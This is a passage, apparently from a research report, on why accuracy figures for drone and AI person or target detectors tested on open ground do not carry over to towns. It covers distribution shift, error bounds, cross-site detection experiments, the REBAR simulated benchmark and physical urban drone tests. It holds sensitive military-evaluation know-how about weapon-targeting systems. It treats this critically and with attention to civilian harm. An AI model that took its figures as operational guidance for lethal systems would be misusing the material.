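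*Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes a method that caps large weights, and *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses raising them to a power, which only partly applies the correction. Capping the civilians' weight at 30 would cut the scatter by about two thirds, but would also lower the expected estimate from 18% to 6%. This trade-off can be worthwhile in training, where the aim is a good classifier. The first paper notes that weighting may be unnecessary for finding the best classifier but is generally needed for an unbiased estimate of its risk. A safety test is meant to estimate that risk, and here a cap moves the estimate back towards the reassuringly low field result.

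### Appearance, mix and meaning

Importance weighting also requires the tester to know what kind of change has taken place. Suppose a drone films 100 people in the field test. Fifty carry something long: 40 fighters with rifles and 10 farmers with tools. Of the 50 with empty hands, 10 are fighters and 40 are civilians. Rifles and tools look alike from the drone's height, and the software labels everyone who carries something long as a target, so its precision is 80%.

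The system films another 100 people from above the town, and 35 of them carry something long. Nobody has labelled this footage, and at least three explanations fit it.

| What changed | Fighters among the 35 | Civilians labelled as targets | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance: long objects are less common, but as likely as before to mean a fighter | 28 | 7 | 80% |
| Mix: there are fewer fighters, but fighters and civilians each carry long objects as often as before | 20 | 15 | 57% |
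| Meaning: it is harvest time, and most people with long objects are farmers | 5 | 30 | 14% |

A change in appearance, or "covariate shift", alters how often each image occurs but not how likely a given image is to show a fighter or a civilian. Dust and evening light are typical causes. The right weight for each image is then the ratio of its frequencies in the two settings. A change in mix, or "label shift", alters the proportions of fighters and civilians but not what either group looks like, so the right weight for each group is the ratio of its proportions in the two settings. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the same labelled data from one setting and unlabelled data from another fit both explanations, yet the two explanations imply different error rates. A method that is right under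 one is therefore wrong under the other, and the tester needs other information to know which change occurred.

Weights calculated from images cannot correct an error rate when the same appearance means something different in the new setting. Such weights must treat a bank guard with a rifle the same as a fighter who looks exactly like him. If every armed man on the test range was a fighter, the software made no errors there by labelling armed men as targets, and weighting the results leaves that count at zero. In a town where half of the armed men are guards, the same software is wrong about half of the armed men it labels.

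The tester could weight the test results by each person's true status as well as by the image. But then the test set would have to include armed civilians, and the tester would need to know how common they are in the town. Retraining on the same images would not help either, because software that has only the image gives the same score to two men who look the same in it. Any outside information the system uses to tell them apart would need its own test.

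### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

Another approach gives up on calculating the town's error rate and looks for a ceiling on it. The best-known result of this type comes from Ben-David and colleagues, who did not assume that labels mean the same thing in both places. In plain terms, with a chosen level of confidence:

error in the town ≤ error in the field + ½ × divergence + sampling term + λ

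The error in the field is the one term that an ordinary test measures.

The divergence measures how different the field and the town are, relative to the family of classifiers that the system belongs to. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some share of the images from the field and some share of those from the town. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two shares across all pairs. It ranges from 0 to 2 and can be estimated from unlabelled images alone.

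The sampling term allows for having a limited number of images:

sampling term = 4 × √((2d × ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m)

Here m is the number of unlabelled images from each place, and δ is the accepted chance that the ceiling does not hold. The VC dimension d measures the family's flexibility as the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way.

Finally, λ is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the family can achieve over both places. If λ is large, no classifier in the family works well in both places, so good results in the field are no reason to expect good results in the town.

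The bound is of little use for the non-targets of the invented detector. Suppose the family includes two classifiers that disagree on every image of a person and on no others. They disagree on 1% of the field images and 90% of the town images, so half the divergence is at least 89%. The bound is then at least 89.3% before adding the last two terms, while the true rate is 18%. If some pair can tell every town image from every field image, for example by the buildings, half the divergence is 100%, so the bound is at least 100% and rules out no error rate. With a very simple family (d = 10), 1,000 images from each place and δ at 5%, the sampling term alone is about 158%. A million images would reduce it to about 7%, but the term grows with the family's flexibility, and the networks that recognise objects in images are vastly more flexible than this family.

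λ causes a different kind of trouble. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that measuring it usually takes at least some labelled data from the new setting, which is what the tester was hoping to do without. Ben-David and colleagues expected differences in labelling to be small in practice, which is fair for spam or for grammar. It is a much worse guess for armed men in a town.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, describe bounds of this kind as often intractable and usually too loose to be informative, and offer a tighter one. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the system on the old data and disagree with it as much as possible on unlabelled data from the new setting. If even this critic rarely disagrees with the system on the new data, the system's error there is probably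 low. Across many image datasets, the bound held almost every time and stayed informative, even where accuracy fell by 70%.

This bound helps a tester who has footage of a town but no labels. It assumes that the true labels are no more damaging to the system than the critic's, and Rosenfeld and Garg state that no bound is possible without some assumption. Their tests used datasets whose labels describe what is in the picture, but a guard's status may not be visible in a picture. The bound also applies to the average error, so it could be low even if the error on people with long tools is high.

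Some methods estimate the error rate instead of bounding it. Garg and colleagues' method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled cases above it equals the system's accuracy on those cases. The share of unlabelled cases from the new setting that exceed the same threshold is then the estimate of accuracy there. These estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But when Rosenfeld and Garg compared estimates of this kind with their own bound, the estimates usually put accuracy too high, and the gap grew as true accuracy fell. They would therefore be least reliable in a town that differs greatly from the test range.

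### When the opponent adapts

So far we have assumed that the town stays as it was when the tester filmed it. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) studies people who react to a classifier, which makes the distribution in use depend on the classifier. The same weighting formula still holds, but p_town(x) is now the mix of cases after people have reacted, and nobody has footage of that mix before deployment.

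In the "mix" row of the table, the software labelled 20 fighters and 15 civilians as targets. If 15 of those fighters stop carrying rifles openly, it labels 5 fighters and the same 15 civilians, and precision falls from 57% to 25%, although neither the software nor the civilians have changed. Unarmed people in the footage are also now more likely to be fighters, which is a change in meaning. A commander who responds by lowering the decision threshold may then raise the error rate on real civilians. The opponent's single reaction has therefore undermined all the other premises. In an uncontested town this problem doesn't arise, and estimates from last month's footage are more reliable.

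### What does carry over

Many results from open-terrain tests remain valid in a town. An engine's failure rate depends on running hours, temperature, dust and load, not on whether people are below. If the range was as hot and dusty as the town, the results on the airframe carry over. Engine failures are also easy to label consistently, because it is clear whether an engine has stopped. The delay between detection and action on the same hardware carries over too, as does the detail that a camera resolves at a given height in clear air.

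Navigation and communication results carry over in part. The accuracy of satellite positioning over a plain is good evidence of its accuracy for a drone high above the rooftops with a clear view of the sky. But between tall buildings, walls block and reflect the signals. They affect radio links in similar ways, and jamming can invalidate both the navigation and the communication results.

Poor recognition results also tend to carry over better than good ones. A detector that misses people in plain view at noon will probably not find them behind market stalls, so a cheap test on an empty range can be enough to reject a system. But a thermal camera that performs poorly over hot sand might do better in a shaded street.

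Similarity between two places justifies carrying over a recognition error rate if the tester can name the features on which the rate depends, has compared them in both places, and has grounds for thinking that the labels are stable. Results from one market town could reasonably apply to the next one down the valley in the same month if the crops, clothing, sensors and flying height are the same and there is no new armed group. Lin and colleagues describe a comparable standard for automated cars, a checklist for crash studies under which researchers should account for geography, road type and operating conditions when they compare a car with human drivers. They treat the conditions of use as part of the safety claim, so a conclusion beyond those conditions needs new evidence.

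Similarity that a computer measures from raw images is weaker support for carrying over an error rate. In *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, Sikar and Garcez (2024) brightened and darkened the images that a simulated self-driving car used to steer. Steering became unsafe at between 40 and 80 steps of added brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255. They propose measuring how far new images are from the training images, and stopping the system or handing control to a person when that distance passes a set limit. This could catch glare or dusk. But the distance is based on the spread of pixel values, which would barely change if a guard in the same clothes replaced a fighter.

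### Failures that testing never revealed

The false inference can also mislead the people who supervise the weapon. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, a report for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, argues that data in war will differ from the data developers used to build and test a system. Some failures are therefore certain, but nobody can know in advance what they will be.

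*Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, a Popular Science article about the report, explains that if testing showed that a camera mistakes trees for civilians, soldiers would know to watch for that error. But if an infrared sensor mistook a cluster of hot radiators for people, and no test had included radiators, they would have no reason to doubt it until the shooting was over. Holland Michel told the magazine that soldiers might also act on a drone's mistaken report that an area probably held few civilians, without time to check it.

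A test on an empty range reveals failures involving rocks, bushes and sheds. Operators who have learned about these failures will be suspicious of a target that might be a shed, but less suspicious of one that might be a farmer. Human review would then be weakest on the errors that the test left out. This argument rests on how people can be expected to behave, and neither the article nor UNIDIR's summary of the report includes an experiment with operators to support it. It is still plausible, and Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, expects AI weapons to share the latent failure modes of self-driving cars.

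Holland Michel goes further in UNIDIR (2021), the press release for the report, and calls the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unforeseeable" seems too strong for many of the errors that matter here. People can foresee that the warm objects in a town will include radiators and that farmers will carry long tools at harvest.

The difference affects who can be held responsible for the harm. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, observe that it may be impossible to hold people responsible for a technical failure they could not specifically have anticipated, although knowing that all such systems fail might itself be a reason to expect harm. A commander who tests a system only on an empty range and then sends it into a town has a weaker excuse, because it was obvious beforehand that the test had left out civilians.

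## Experiments that move a detector to new places

Researchers can measure how a detector's error rate changes with the setting by training it in one place and testing it, unchanged, in another. Beery, Van Horn and Perona did this in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) with camera traps, fixed cameras that photograph passing animals. Their software recognised animals much less reliably at locations absent from its training data. Hasan and colleagues (2021) tested pedestrian detectors across different sets of street images and found that those that did well on their own dataset often did badly on others. The WILDS benchmark, published the same year, contains ten datasets with real-world changes between training and testing, such as new camera-trap sites and new hospitals. Lin and colleagues cite it as evidence that systems in use often face conditions unlike those they were developed in.

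Recent experiments apply the same design to drones, thermal cameras and large pretrained models. Several also count missed people and false detections separately. Most of these detectors look for people in general, so a typical false detection is a rock reported as a person. This error would be a civilian false alarm in a system that warns of civilians, and could lead to a target false positive in a weapon that attacks people.

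### Mountain searches

Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, trained YOLO11n, a small standard detector, on aerial pictures from mountain search exercises at 15 locations. They trained it on some locations, set the decision threshold at another and tested it at the rest, rotating the groups until they had tested it at every location. They chose the threshold to allow 0.5 false detections per picture. At the new locations, the detector made 0.87 per picture in one run and 1.70 in another, which is 1.7 and 3.4 times the intended number. It found 45% of the people in one run and 53% in the other.

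The two runs used the same training procedure but different software versions, so the size of the overshoot is uncertain by a factor of two. At two pictures a second, even the lower figure means about 100 false detections a minute, although many of them may come from a single rock.

Venkat and Anjali then had a second, larger model recheck the detector's 16 strongest detections in each picture. That raised the share of people found from 45% to 54%. False detections fell from an average of 0.86 per picture to 0.64, but they fell at only six of the 15 locations, so Venkat and Anjali don't claim a reduction.

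Some published test sets do not test detectors in new places, although they appear to. In the version of the mountain dataset that Venkat and Anjali downloaded, 66 of the 103 test pictures were exact copies of training pictures. In HIT-UAV, a set of thermal drone images, the published training and test sets both contain frames from what seem to be the same recordings. A very small detector that Venkat and Anjali built found 32.7% of people with the published split. When they kept whole recordings out of training, it found 12.3% and made more false detections. They inferred the recordings from file numbers and call the comparison exploratory, but the gap is large enough that a buyer should ask how a vendor split its data.

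A detector can also match the best published results on a benchmark and fail in a real search. *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR* (Manzini and Murphy, 2023) reports a test of such a detector on drone imagery from the search for Patricia Wu-Murad in Japan. The detector had reached 78.6% precision and 84.0% recall on the mountain dataset, according to Venkat and Anjali. In the imagery from Japan, it mistook rocks and tree limbs for people, missed members of the search team and produced no useful leads.

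Part of an apparent gap between places may come from the labels. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a dataset for detecting landmines on the surface, with training pictures from Italy and a further test set from the United States. The American labels had the two mine types swapped, so correct identifications did not count. Correcting the swap raised the average precision of one family of detectors in the American test by about 25 points out of 100, a difference that readers would otherwise have attributed to the change of country.

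Other mine tests still had a real drop in accuracy. Lekhak and colleagues cite work by Baur and colleagues in which a detector was 99.3% accurate on a test set that developers had only partly kept out of training, and 71.5% accurate on one that they had kept out completely.

Researchers have done much less direct testing of season than of terrain. Lekhak and colleagues mention another mine dataset whose creators expect gaps between snowy, sunny and grassy conditions, but controlled tests of person detection across seasons seem to be lacking.

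### Height and heat

Changing a drone's height can reverse which detector performs better. Venkat and Anjali flew a drone over a trail that none of their models had seen, while one person in red walked along it. They measured how often the walker was among a detector's 16 strongest detections, a looser standard than a confirmed find. A YOLO11n detector trained on mountain pictures and run on full-resolution tiles of each frame met this standard in 92% of frames from 117 metres and 4% from 9 metres. With its original training on everyday photographs, the same detector met it in at best 16% of frames from 117 metres and 88% from 9 metres. The trial covered only one person at one site, but someone testing at just one of these heights would have chosen the worse detector for the other.

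In *FlyPose*, Farooq, Brenner and Stütz (2026) took a detector trained on ground-level images and measured how much it helped to add aerial images to the training data in stages. The table gives the detector's average precision for people, out of 100. This version of the score averages over several overlap requirements, some of them strict, so it tends to be lower than the one described earlier.

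| Training data | Ground-level photographs | City drone images | Thermal drone images | Mixed aerial images (FlyPose-104) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-level images only | 61 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Then city drone images | 21 | 21 | 7 | 22 |
| Then eight more aerial datasets as well | 22 | 21 | 53 | 23 |
| Then ground-level photographs again | 61 | 20 | 49 | 25 |

The score on thermal images rose from 7 to 53 once the training data included thermal images. Some of these came from HIT-UAV, the source of the thermal test set, so recordings shared between training and test may have inflated the 53. The last column, FlyPose-104, is more informative about new places because it is the only test set here with no counterpart in the training data. Adding city drone images to the training data doubled the FlyPose-104 score, and adding eight more datasets barely raised it further.

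Farooq and colleagues also report average recall, the share of people the detector finds when allowed up to 100 guesses per image. On FlyPose-104, average recall rose from 46% to 49% over the extra training, while average precision more than doubled. So the training mostly made the detector better at ranking real people above false boxes, and the detector found few people it had missed before. But FlyPose-104 has only 193 people in 104 images.

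Moving a detector between visible-light and thermal images seems even harder, based on *FlyPose* and a test with drones as the targets. In *Unlocking Thermal Aerial Imaging* (2025), a detector trained on visible-light images of drones had an average precision of 43 on thermal images. A detector of the same design trained on thermal images scored above 99. The difference isn't due to the change of sensor alone, because the two training sets also differed in angle of view, and the thermal detector was tested on images from the same dataset it was trained on.

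*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison because it uses footage of the same flights at the same sites from two thermal cameras. On footage from the FLIR camera, a detector trained on InfraTec footage scored 61, against 63 for one trained on FLIR footage. On InfraTec footage, a detector trained on FLIR footage scored 46, against 69 for one trained on InfraTec footage. One camera's results are therefore a poor guide to another's until someone has tested the switch in the relevant direction.

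### Buildings, crowds and people who lie still

Lenhard and colleagues also counted misses and false detections separately for each background. Their targets were drones, which are easier to define than civilians, but they compared open and built-up surroundings unusually directly. The training data included all of these backgrounds.

| Background | Drones missed | Share of detections that were wrong |
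|---|---|---|
| Water | 12% | 1.3% |
| Sky | 22% | 3.3% |
| Mountains | 51% | 2.0% |
| Jungle | 58% | 0.9% |
| Buildings | 64% | 11.1% |
| Urban areas | 68% | 2.4% |

The detector missed about one drone in eight over water and about two in three in urban areas. Buildings made up 43% of the training pictures, so a lack of training examples doesn't explain the urban result. False detections rose clearly only against buildings, partly because the detector mistook aircraft for drones. The share of drones missed rose from 38% to 65% when a drone was about as warm as its surroundings. The targets also differed in size and distance between backgrounds, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of buildings.

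Partial concealment is the most consistent problem in detecting people. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compared eight pedestrian detectors for automated driving and found that hiding parts of the body consistently raised the share of pedestrians they missed. Venkat and Anjali filmed from 60 metres and higher a person in ordinary earth-toned clothes who stayed still, lying in the open, sitting at a tree or half under branches. No detector placed the person among its 16 strongest detections in more than 7.5% of frames. When the same person wore a bright vest, the best result was 100% of frames at 90 metres and 95% at 60. Height, pose and cover changed together in these clips, and the samples are small. But civilians sheltering from a fight tend to stay still and under cover, and few wear bright vests.

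Looking for longer with a different sensor can help with both kinds of error. Venkat and Anjali describe a drone by Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber that merges thermal images taken along its flight path to blur out the foliage. In 17 field experiments it found 38 of 42 hidden people, with one false alert on planned routes. It flew at about 35 metres and one metre per second, and the people had to stay still. A fast drone over a busy street would face very different conditions.

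In a crowd, one camera can also see people who are hidden from another. *MV2GF* (2026), a detector that combines camera views, missed fewer pedestrians and made fewer false detections than an older method in example scenes with camera layouts that were not in its training data. A town would need to have the cameras in place before it could use such a detector.

### Large pretrained detectors

One hope is that bigger models with broader training will not need any of this local data. The main candidates are open-vocabulary detectors, which learn from huge collections of pictures with text. A user types the name of the object to look for.

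Open-vocabulary detectors have done poorly on overhead imagery. In *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, Tsourveloudis (2026) tested five of them on 3,592 drone and satellite images with 86,558 labelled objects of 80 kinds, such as vehicles and ships. The best, OWLv2, found 25% of the objects, and 69% of its detections were wrong. (Tsourveloudis calls the 69% a false positive rate, but it is 1 minus precision.) When Grounding DINO was prompted with phrases such as "Aerial view of ship", 93% of its detections were correct, but it found only 2% of the objects.

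SAM 3, a later model from Meta, does slightly better. In *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026), its average precision on overhead images was 16.8 out of 100, less than one point above OWLv2, an advantage the paper calls "real but narrow". *Generalized Small Object Detection* (2026) reports that SAM 3 does reasonably well on small, crowded objects if a user points to an example in the image, and noticeably worse if the user only types a name. A few labelled examples from the new setting can improve results a lot. *SAM 3* (2025), the model's own paper, reports that minimal extra training closed the model's gap on a collection of 100 varied datasets.

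The forest experiment by Kim and colleagues shows most clearly how extra training affects each kind of error. They found that detectors with similar average precision raised very different numbers of false alarms. They then trained the same four detectors further on forest pictures, with no location appearing in both the training and test sets. Average precision for people rose in all four when the query named a person and five kinds of belongings. The table shows the number of false "person" boxes on the 4,400 test pictures with nobody in them, before and after the extra training.

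| Detector | Query names only "person" | Query also names five kinds of belongings |
|---|---|---|
| GroundingDINO | 3,977 → 5,172 | 1,467 → 301 |
| GLIP | 89,942 → 27,913 | 91,457 → 3,172 |
| OmDet-Turbo | 3,686 → 3,790 | 2,642 → 1,375 |
| OWLv2 | 0 → 216 | 0 → 216 |

With only "person" in the query, GroundingDINO's average precision rose from 56 to 65, but it also made about 30% more false boxes at the same threshold. When the query also named clothes, hats, shoes, gloves and bags, false boxes fell by four fifths. Kim and colleagues suggest that a detector with no label for jackets may label a jacket on the ground as "person", though they say their results don't prove this. If the same thing happens in target recognition, a system whose only labels are kinds of target would be a poor choice for a market, because it might label ordinary objects as targets.

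Giving a detector more names to look for does not always help it find more objects. When Tsourveloudis gave Grounding DINO all 80 names at once, it found 218 objects. It found 3,409 when given only the names of things in each picture, one at a time, but a drone over an unfamiliar town would not have that list in advance.

The wording of the query also affects accuracy. In the forest test, GLIP's average precision for people fell from 57 to 22 on the same pictures when the query used "hiker" instead of "person". Extra training lowered GroundingDINO's score from 54 to 39 when the query used "missing person", but raised it with "person". Anyone who types "civilian" into such a detector would have to test that word separately.

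Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, used an image generator to insert objects into pictures of streets. Open-vocabulary detectors overlooked some of the objects, and whether they missed an object depended more on its location than on what it was.

Newer models have narrowed the gap mostly where developers could train them on examples from the new setting. That training improved the ranking of detections more than it reduced the number of people missed. At a fixed threshold, false alarms fell in some experiments and rose in others, so testers should be least willing to rely on a newer model's reputation for this type of error.

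### Accuracy that carries over

A developer who chooses the model that scores best in a familiar place will still often have chosen a good one for a new place. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller and colleagues, 2021) found a strong correlation, across many models, between accuracy in a familiar setting and accuracy in a changed one. Baek and colleagues (2022) built on this to predict accuracy in a new setting from how often models agree with each other there.

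Some researchers now build the correlation between original and shifted scores into their measures of robustness. *RT-DETR-World* (2026) measures robustness by taking a detector's average precision on a shifted version of a standard dataset and subtracting 45% of its average precision on the original. A detector that scores 50 on the original therefore needs more than 22.5 on the shifted version to get a positive robustness score. This method assumes that the two scores are regularly related and that detectors lose most of their original score on the shifted version.

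The relation has exceptions. Lekhak and colleagues compared 35 detector configurations, and the best one in Italy, with an average precision of 91, was not the best in the United States, where a different design led with 80. A change at the top is compatible with a strong correlation over all 35, but a buyer usually picks from the top. *Moving Like a Human* (2026) describes a tracker that uses motion to find people from a drone. Versions without the motion information scored roughly ten times lower on an unfamiliar drone dataset, a weakness that the tracker's usual test had not revealed. (The people in the unfamiliar pictures were also much smaller.)

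Farooq and colleagues found that training a detector on city drone images improved its aerial scores but cut its ground-level score from 61 to 21. Ranking the two versions by ground-level score would therefore put the worse aerial detector first.

A new dataset can also be easier than the old one. One of Lenhard and colleagues' detectors scored 42 on the dataset it was trained for and 75 on a second dataset, where the detector trained for that dataset scored 69. Another detector trained elsewhere missed 64% of the drones in the second dataset, compared with 76% for the detector trained for it, but more of its detections were wrong (3.0% compared with 0.4%). A change of setting is therefore a reason to measure again, but not to assume that every type of error will increase.

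Even a perfect ranking would not supply the error rate. Suppose three detectors miss these shares of the people in a test on open ground, and that two towns are possible (all numbers are invented):

| Detector | Open ground | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 5% | 8% | 40% |
| Second choice | 10% | 15% | 55% |
| Third choice | 20% | 30% | 70% |

The detectors rank in the same order in both towns as on open ground, so buying the top-ranked one was the right choice. But that detector misses one person in twelve in Town A and two in five in Town B. A commander estimating harm to civilians needs to know which miss rate applies, and can't learn that from the ranking.

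Miller and colleagues' correlation compares many models' scores in the same two settings. To predict a model's score in a new place, a tester needs to know how scores there relate to scores in the original setting. This requires either testing models in the new place or assuming that it resembles a place already tested. Baek and colleagues' method needs no labels from the new place, but it also relies on a regular relation that could fail there.

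Accuracy also combines all errors into one number, so it could match the prediction in the new town even if the detector misses fewer vans and more people there.

### "Person" is not "civilian"

Nearly all of these datasets label people as "person" or "pedestrian", or contain no people at all. According to *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), developers built many of the aerial datasets for specific tasks, such as search and rescue, and one of them shows crowded beaches. A detector gets full credit for marking everyone on a beach, without having to distinguish a lifeguard from a soldier. The experiments therefore provide fairly good evidence about how often detectors miss civilians, but almost none about how often software mistakes a farmer with a hoe for a fighter.

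The datasets also cover few places, even when they contain many pictures. The mountain dataset has 3,091 people at 15 locations, with 1,312 at a single location. Venkat and Anjali allow for this by calculating their margins of error over locations instead of pictures, which makes the margins wide. Their own footage comes from one site on two afternoons. Results from 15 valleys are a reasonable guide to another valley, but a much weaker guide to a town.

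None of the experiments includes an opponent either. The people in the pictures were hikers, shoppers, volunteers and researchers, who had nothing to gain from being missed or from making the software detect people who weren't there. YOLO11n overshot its false alarm target by up to 3.4 times in mountains where nobody was trying to deceive it. Measuring error rates under deception requires tests in which someone plays the enemy, and armed forces run most of these tests.

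## Simulations and trials of military systems

Armed forces publish little of their testing of autonomous systems. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) notes that Project Maven, arguably the most significant US military AI project, has been exempt from reporters' freedom of information requests for years. The public evidence is mostly one simulated benchmark and a series of flight tests with small drones, plus some accuracy figures that reached journalists. Little of this evidence comes from tests against an opponent who tries to deceive the system, but the benchmark does include civilians.

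### Bystanders in a simulated search

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the REBAR benchmark. Diller and colleagues used it to test a simple search program for a four-rotor drone. The program receives the rough location of a target, such as a mobile radar, then flies the drone there and sweeps the area in parallel lines. It identifies or engages the target after meeting conditions that include enough confidence in the detection, sightings from several viewpoints and the same label in consecutive frames.

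The researchers ran the program in 215 simulated set-ups. They varied the drone's direction of approach, the level of concealment, the density of civilians and how near the civilians were. The values they list (four directions, two levels of concealment, three densities and three distances) allow only 72 combinations. The other set-ups presumably used values in between, but the paper does not explain this. It also gives no units for density or distance, so a reader can't tell whether the densest set-up resembles a market or a village road.

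The program classified bystanders, enemy personnel and vehicles well and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets close to bystanders. Diller and colleagues plot this result without giving a number, but they describe the score as low even in easy set-ups. They conclude that the program should not be deployed where civilian bystanders are likely.

In this failure, the software could detect a bystander, label her correctly, and still mark the radar next to her. That makes it different from a target false positive, a missed civilian or a civilian false alarm. The likely reason is that the conditions for engagement Diller and colleagues list all concern the target, not who is standing beside it. If so, better recognition software would not have solved the problem.

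### Separate tests for detection and conduct

A detection test measures whether the system registers the people present, and a conduct test measures what it does after registering them. Suppose a drone encounters 100 scenes, each with a family next to a missile launcher, and always finds the launcher. The table shows in how many scenes it marks the launcher as a target (all numbers are invented).

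| Scenes in which the drone detects the family | With no rule about bystanders | With a rule to hold back when it detects civilians nearby |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 100 | 5 |
| 40 | 100 | 60 |

In the top row, the detection rate is 95% with or without the rule, but the number of families at risk differs by a factor of 20. A report that gave only the detection rate would make the two drones look equally safe. In the right-hand column, the rule is the same and the number of families at risk depends on the detector. A test of the complete system would give the right total in each case, but the developers could not tell from a total of 60 whether to fix the rule or the detector.

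Testers can use REBAR to distinguish faults in a drone's detection from faults in its decisions. They can replace the drone's own vision with perfect information from the simulator, or with information they have degraded by a chosen amount. If the drone marks a target next to a bystander even with perfect information, the fault lies in its decisions, but if it does so only with its own vision, the fault lies in detection.

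Conduct scores also have weaknesses. A drone that never marks anything would get a perfect score for restraint, so testers also need to measure how often it completes its mission, as REBAR does. A fixed-distance rule is easy to score, but the law weighs expected harm against military advantage, so the rule will sometimes be stricter than the law and sometimes, with a large enough warhead, too lax.

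### What a REBAR score means

REBAR reports a readiness score, based on the difficulty of the conditions in the tests the system passed, and the share of test items it passed. Diller and colleagues call this share "confidence", but it is unrelated to a detector's confidence in a label.

The difficulty of an item depends on a table of factors. The example table for spotting vehicles from the air gives rain, fog, altitude and hours from solar noon each a rating from 10 to 100. A run counts only at the lowest of these ratings. For example, a flight might take place five hours from noon (rated between 60 and 70), at an altitude of 3,000 metres (about 50), in a little fog (30) and very light rain (20). If the drone finds the vehicle, the run counts as a 20.

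This rule prevents a developer from offsetting an easy condition with a hard one. If the number of bystanders were a factor, a flight over an empty plain would earn the lowest rating even in the thickest fog, and a test for use in towns ought to work this way. But the rule applies only to factors listed in the table, and the vehicle example has none for bystanders, clutter or decoys. Users can edit the tables, so a buyer needs to see the table as well as the score.

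The way that REBAR combines several items is less intuitive. Diller and colleagues give an example with three items and two runs:

| | Item of difficulty 30 | Item of difficulty 80 | Item of difficulty 50 | Score | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 30 | 100% |
| Run 2 | Fail | Pass | Pass | 50 | 67% |
| Average | | | | 40 | 83% |

The score for a run is the lowest difficulty among the items that the system passed. In the second run, the system fails the easiest item, which then drops out of the calculation, so the score rises from 30 to 50. (This leaves out small adjustments for passing by a wide or narrow margin.) The researchers chose this method because it tracks successes and failures separately, and the failure does show up as a fall in the share of items passed. But a buyer who ranked drones by score alone would prefer one that always fails the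 easiest item and scores 50 to one that passes everything and scores 30. If that item tested whether a drone holds back near bystanders, the buyer would have picked the more dangerous drone.

A dangerous failure can go unnoticed even when both numbers are reported, because the share passed is an average over many items. In this trial, REBAR divided five principles for military AI, including reliability and traceability, into 135 measurable items. If all items counted equally towards one total, a drone could fail the same item about bystanders in every run and still pass more than 99% of items. A pooled error rate has the same problem. Diller and colleagues avoided it by reporting the result for bystanders separately.

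### From the simulator to the street

REBAR's developers acknowledge its limits. Breaking principles down into measurable items takes a lot of work by people who know both robotics and the field of use. A simulation also can't measure whether a physical kill switch works reliably or how well the hardware resists an opponent's manipulation. So far the developers have reported results for only one program, with no real flights. The 215 set-ups cover 12 levels of difficulty, or about 18 per level.

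The good recognition results are the least likely to hold in a real town. The bystanders were computer-generated, and the software may do worse on real people in shade or under awnings. The researchers varied four things, none of which produces a hard negative, such as a farmer with a long tool or an armed guard. Only concealment resembles anything an opponent might do, and it is simpler than deception.

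The poor result on conduct is more likely to carry over. If the program marks targets without accounting for who is nearby, it will do so over a real street too. A simulator is therefore well suited to ruling out such a system, and it lets testers put simulated civilians right beside a target without endangering anyone.

### Small drones in physical tests

*Test Methods and Benchmarking Performance Results for sUAS in Dense Urban Environments* (Norton, Donoghue and Gavriel, 2025) reports more than 100 physical tests of eight small drones for the US Army under the DECISIVE project. The nine test methods cover the radio link, automatic return, hovering, take-off and landing in wind, the view from a perched drone, building inspection, flight through narrow spaces, and mapping. The summary of results for all nine methods includes no measure of how well a drone finds or classifies people.

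Testers often put an eye chart where a civilian might have stood. The chart is a set of nested rings at the bottom of a bucket, each with a gap between 20 and 0.5 millimetres wide. The operator looks through the drone's camera and reports which way each gap points. The method is repeatable, and each gap has one correct answer. But it measures the camera and the operator together, and does not test any software that labels objects.

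The results still matter for civilians, because software can't use detail that the camera doesn't capture. Four drones inspected a one-storey mock building made from shipping containers. The fastest took five minutes and resolved details of 20 millimetres on average, while another took nine minutes and resolved details of about 2 millimetres. A rifle barrel is roughly 20 millimetres thick, so choosing the fastest drone on time alone might leave its operator struggling to tell a rifle from a broom.

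Another test placed drones on a ledge three metres high to look down a corridor. One could read every chart on the ground, and another could read a third of them. The Skydio X2D, which had been among the sharpest in the building test, could not read any because its camera doesn't tilt after landing. It would also miss a civilian standing below it, however good its software was.

Some of the figures in this urban handbook come from open ground. Norton and colleagues describe a version of the radio test among buildings, over distances of up to 200 metres, but the distances they report, up to 1,200 metres, come from a military drop zone with rolling hills. They also ran the automatic return test there, and the Skydio X2D landed 2 metres from its starting point with satellite navigation and 41 metres away when it navigated by camera. An error of 41 metres is an inconvenience on a drop zone, but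 in a town it could put the drone in the wrong street. The tests do not show how large the error would be among buildings, where a camera has more landmarks but also more obstacles.

REBAR includes civilians but no physical drone, while DECISIVE uses physical drones without civilians present. Doing well in both would therefore not show that a drone can recognise real people in a real street.

### The Air Force's missile detector

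The US Air Force did not report a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25% in an older test, though people often cite the test that way. The figures came from Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported them, and Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) picked up the story in December.

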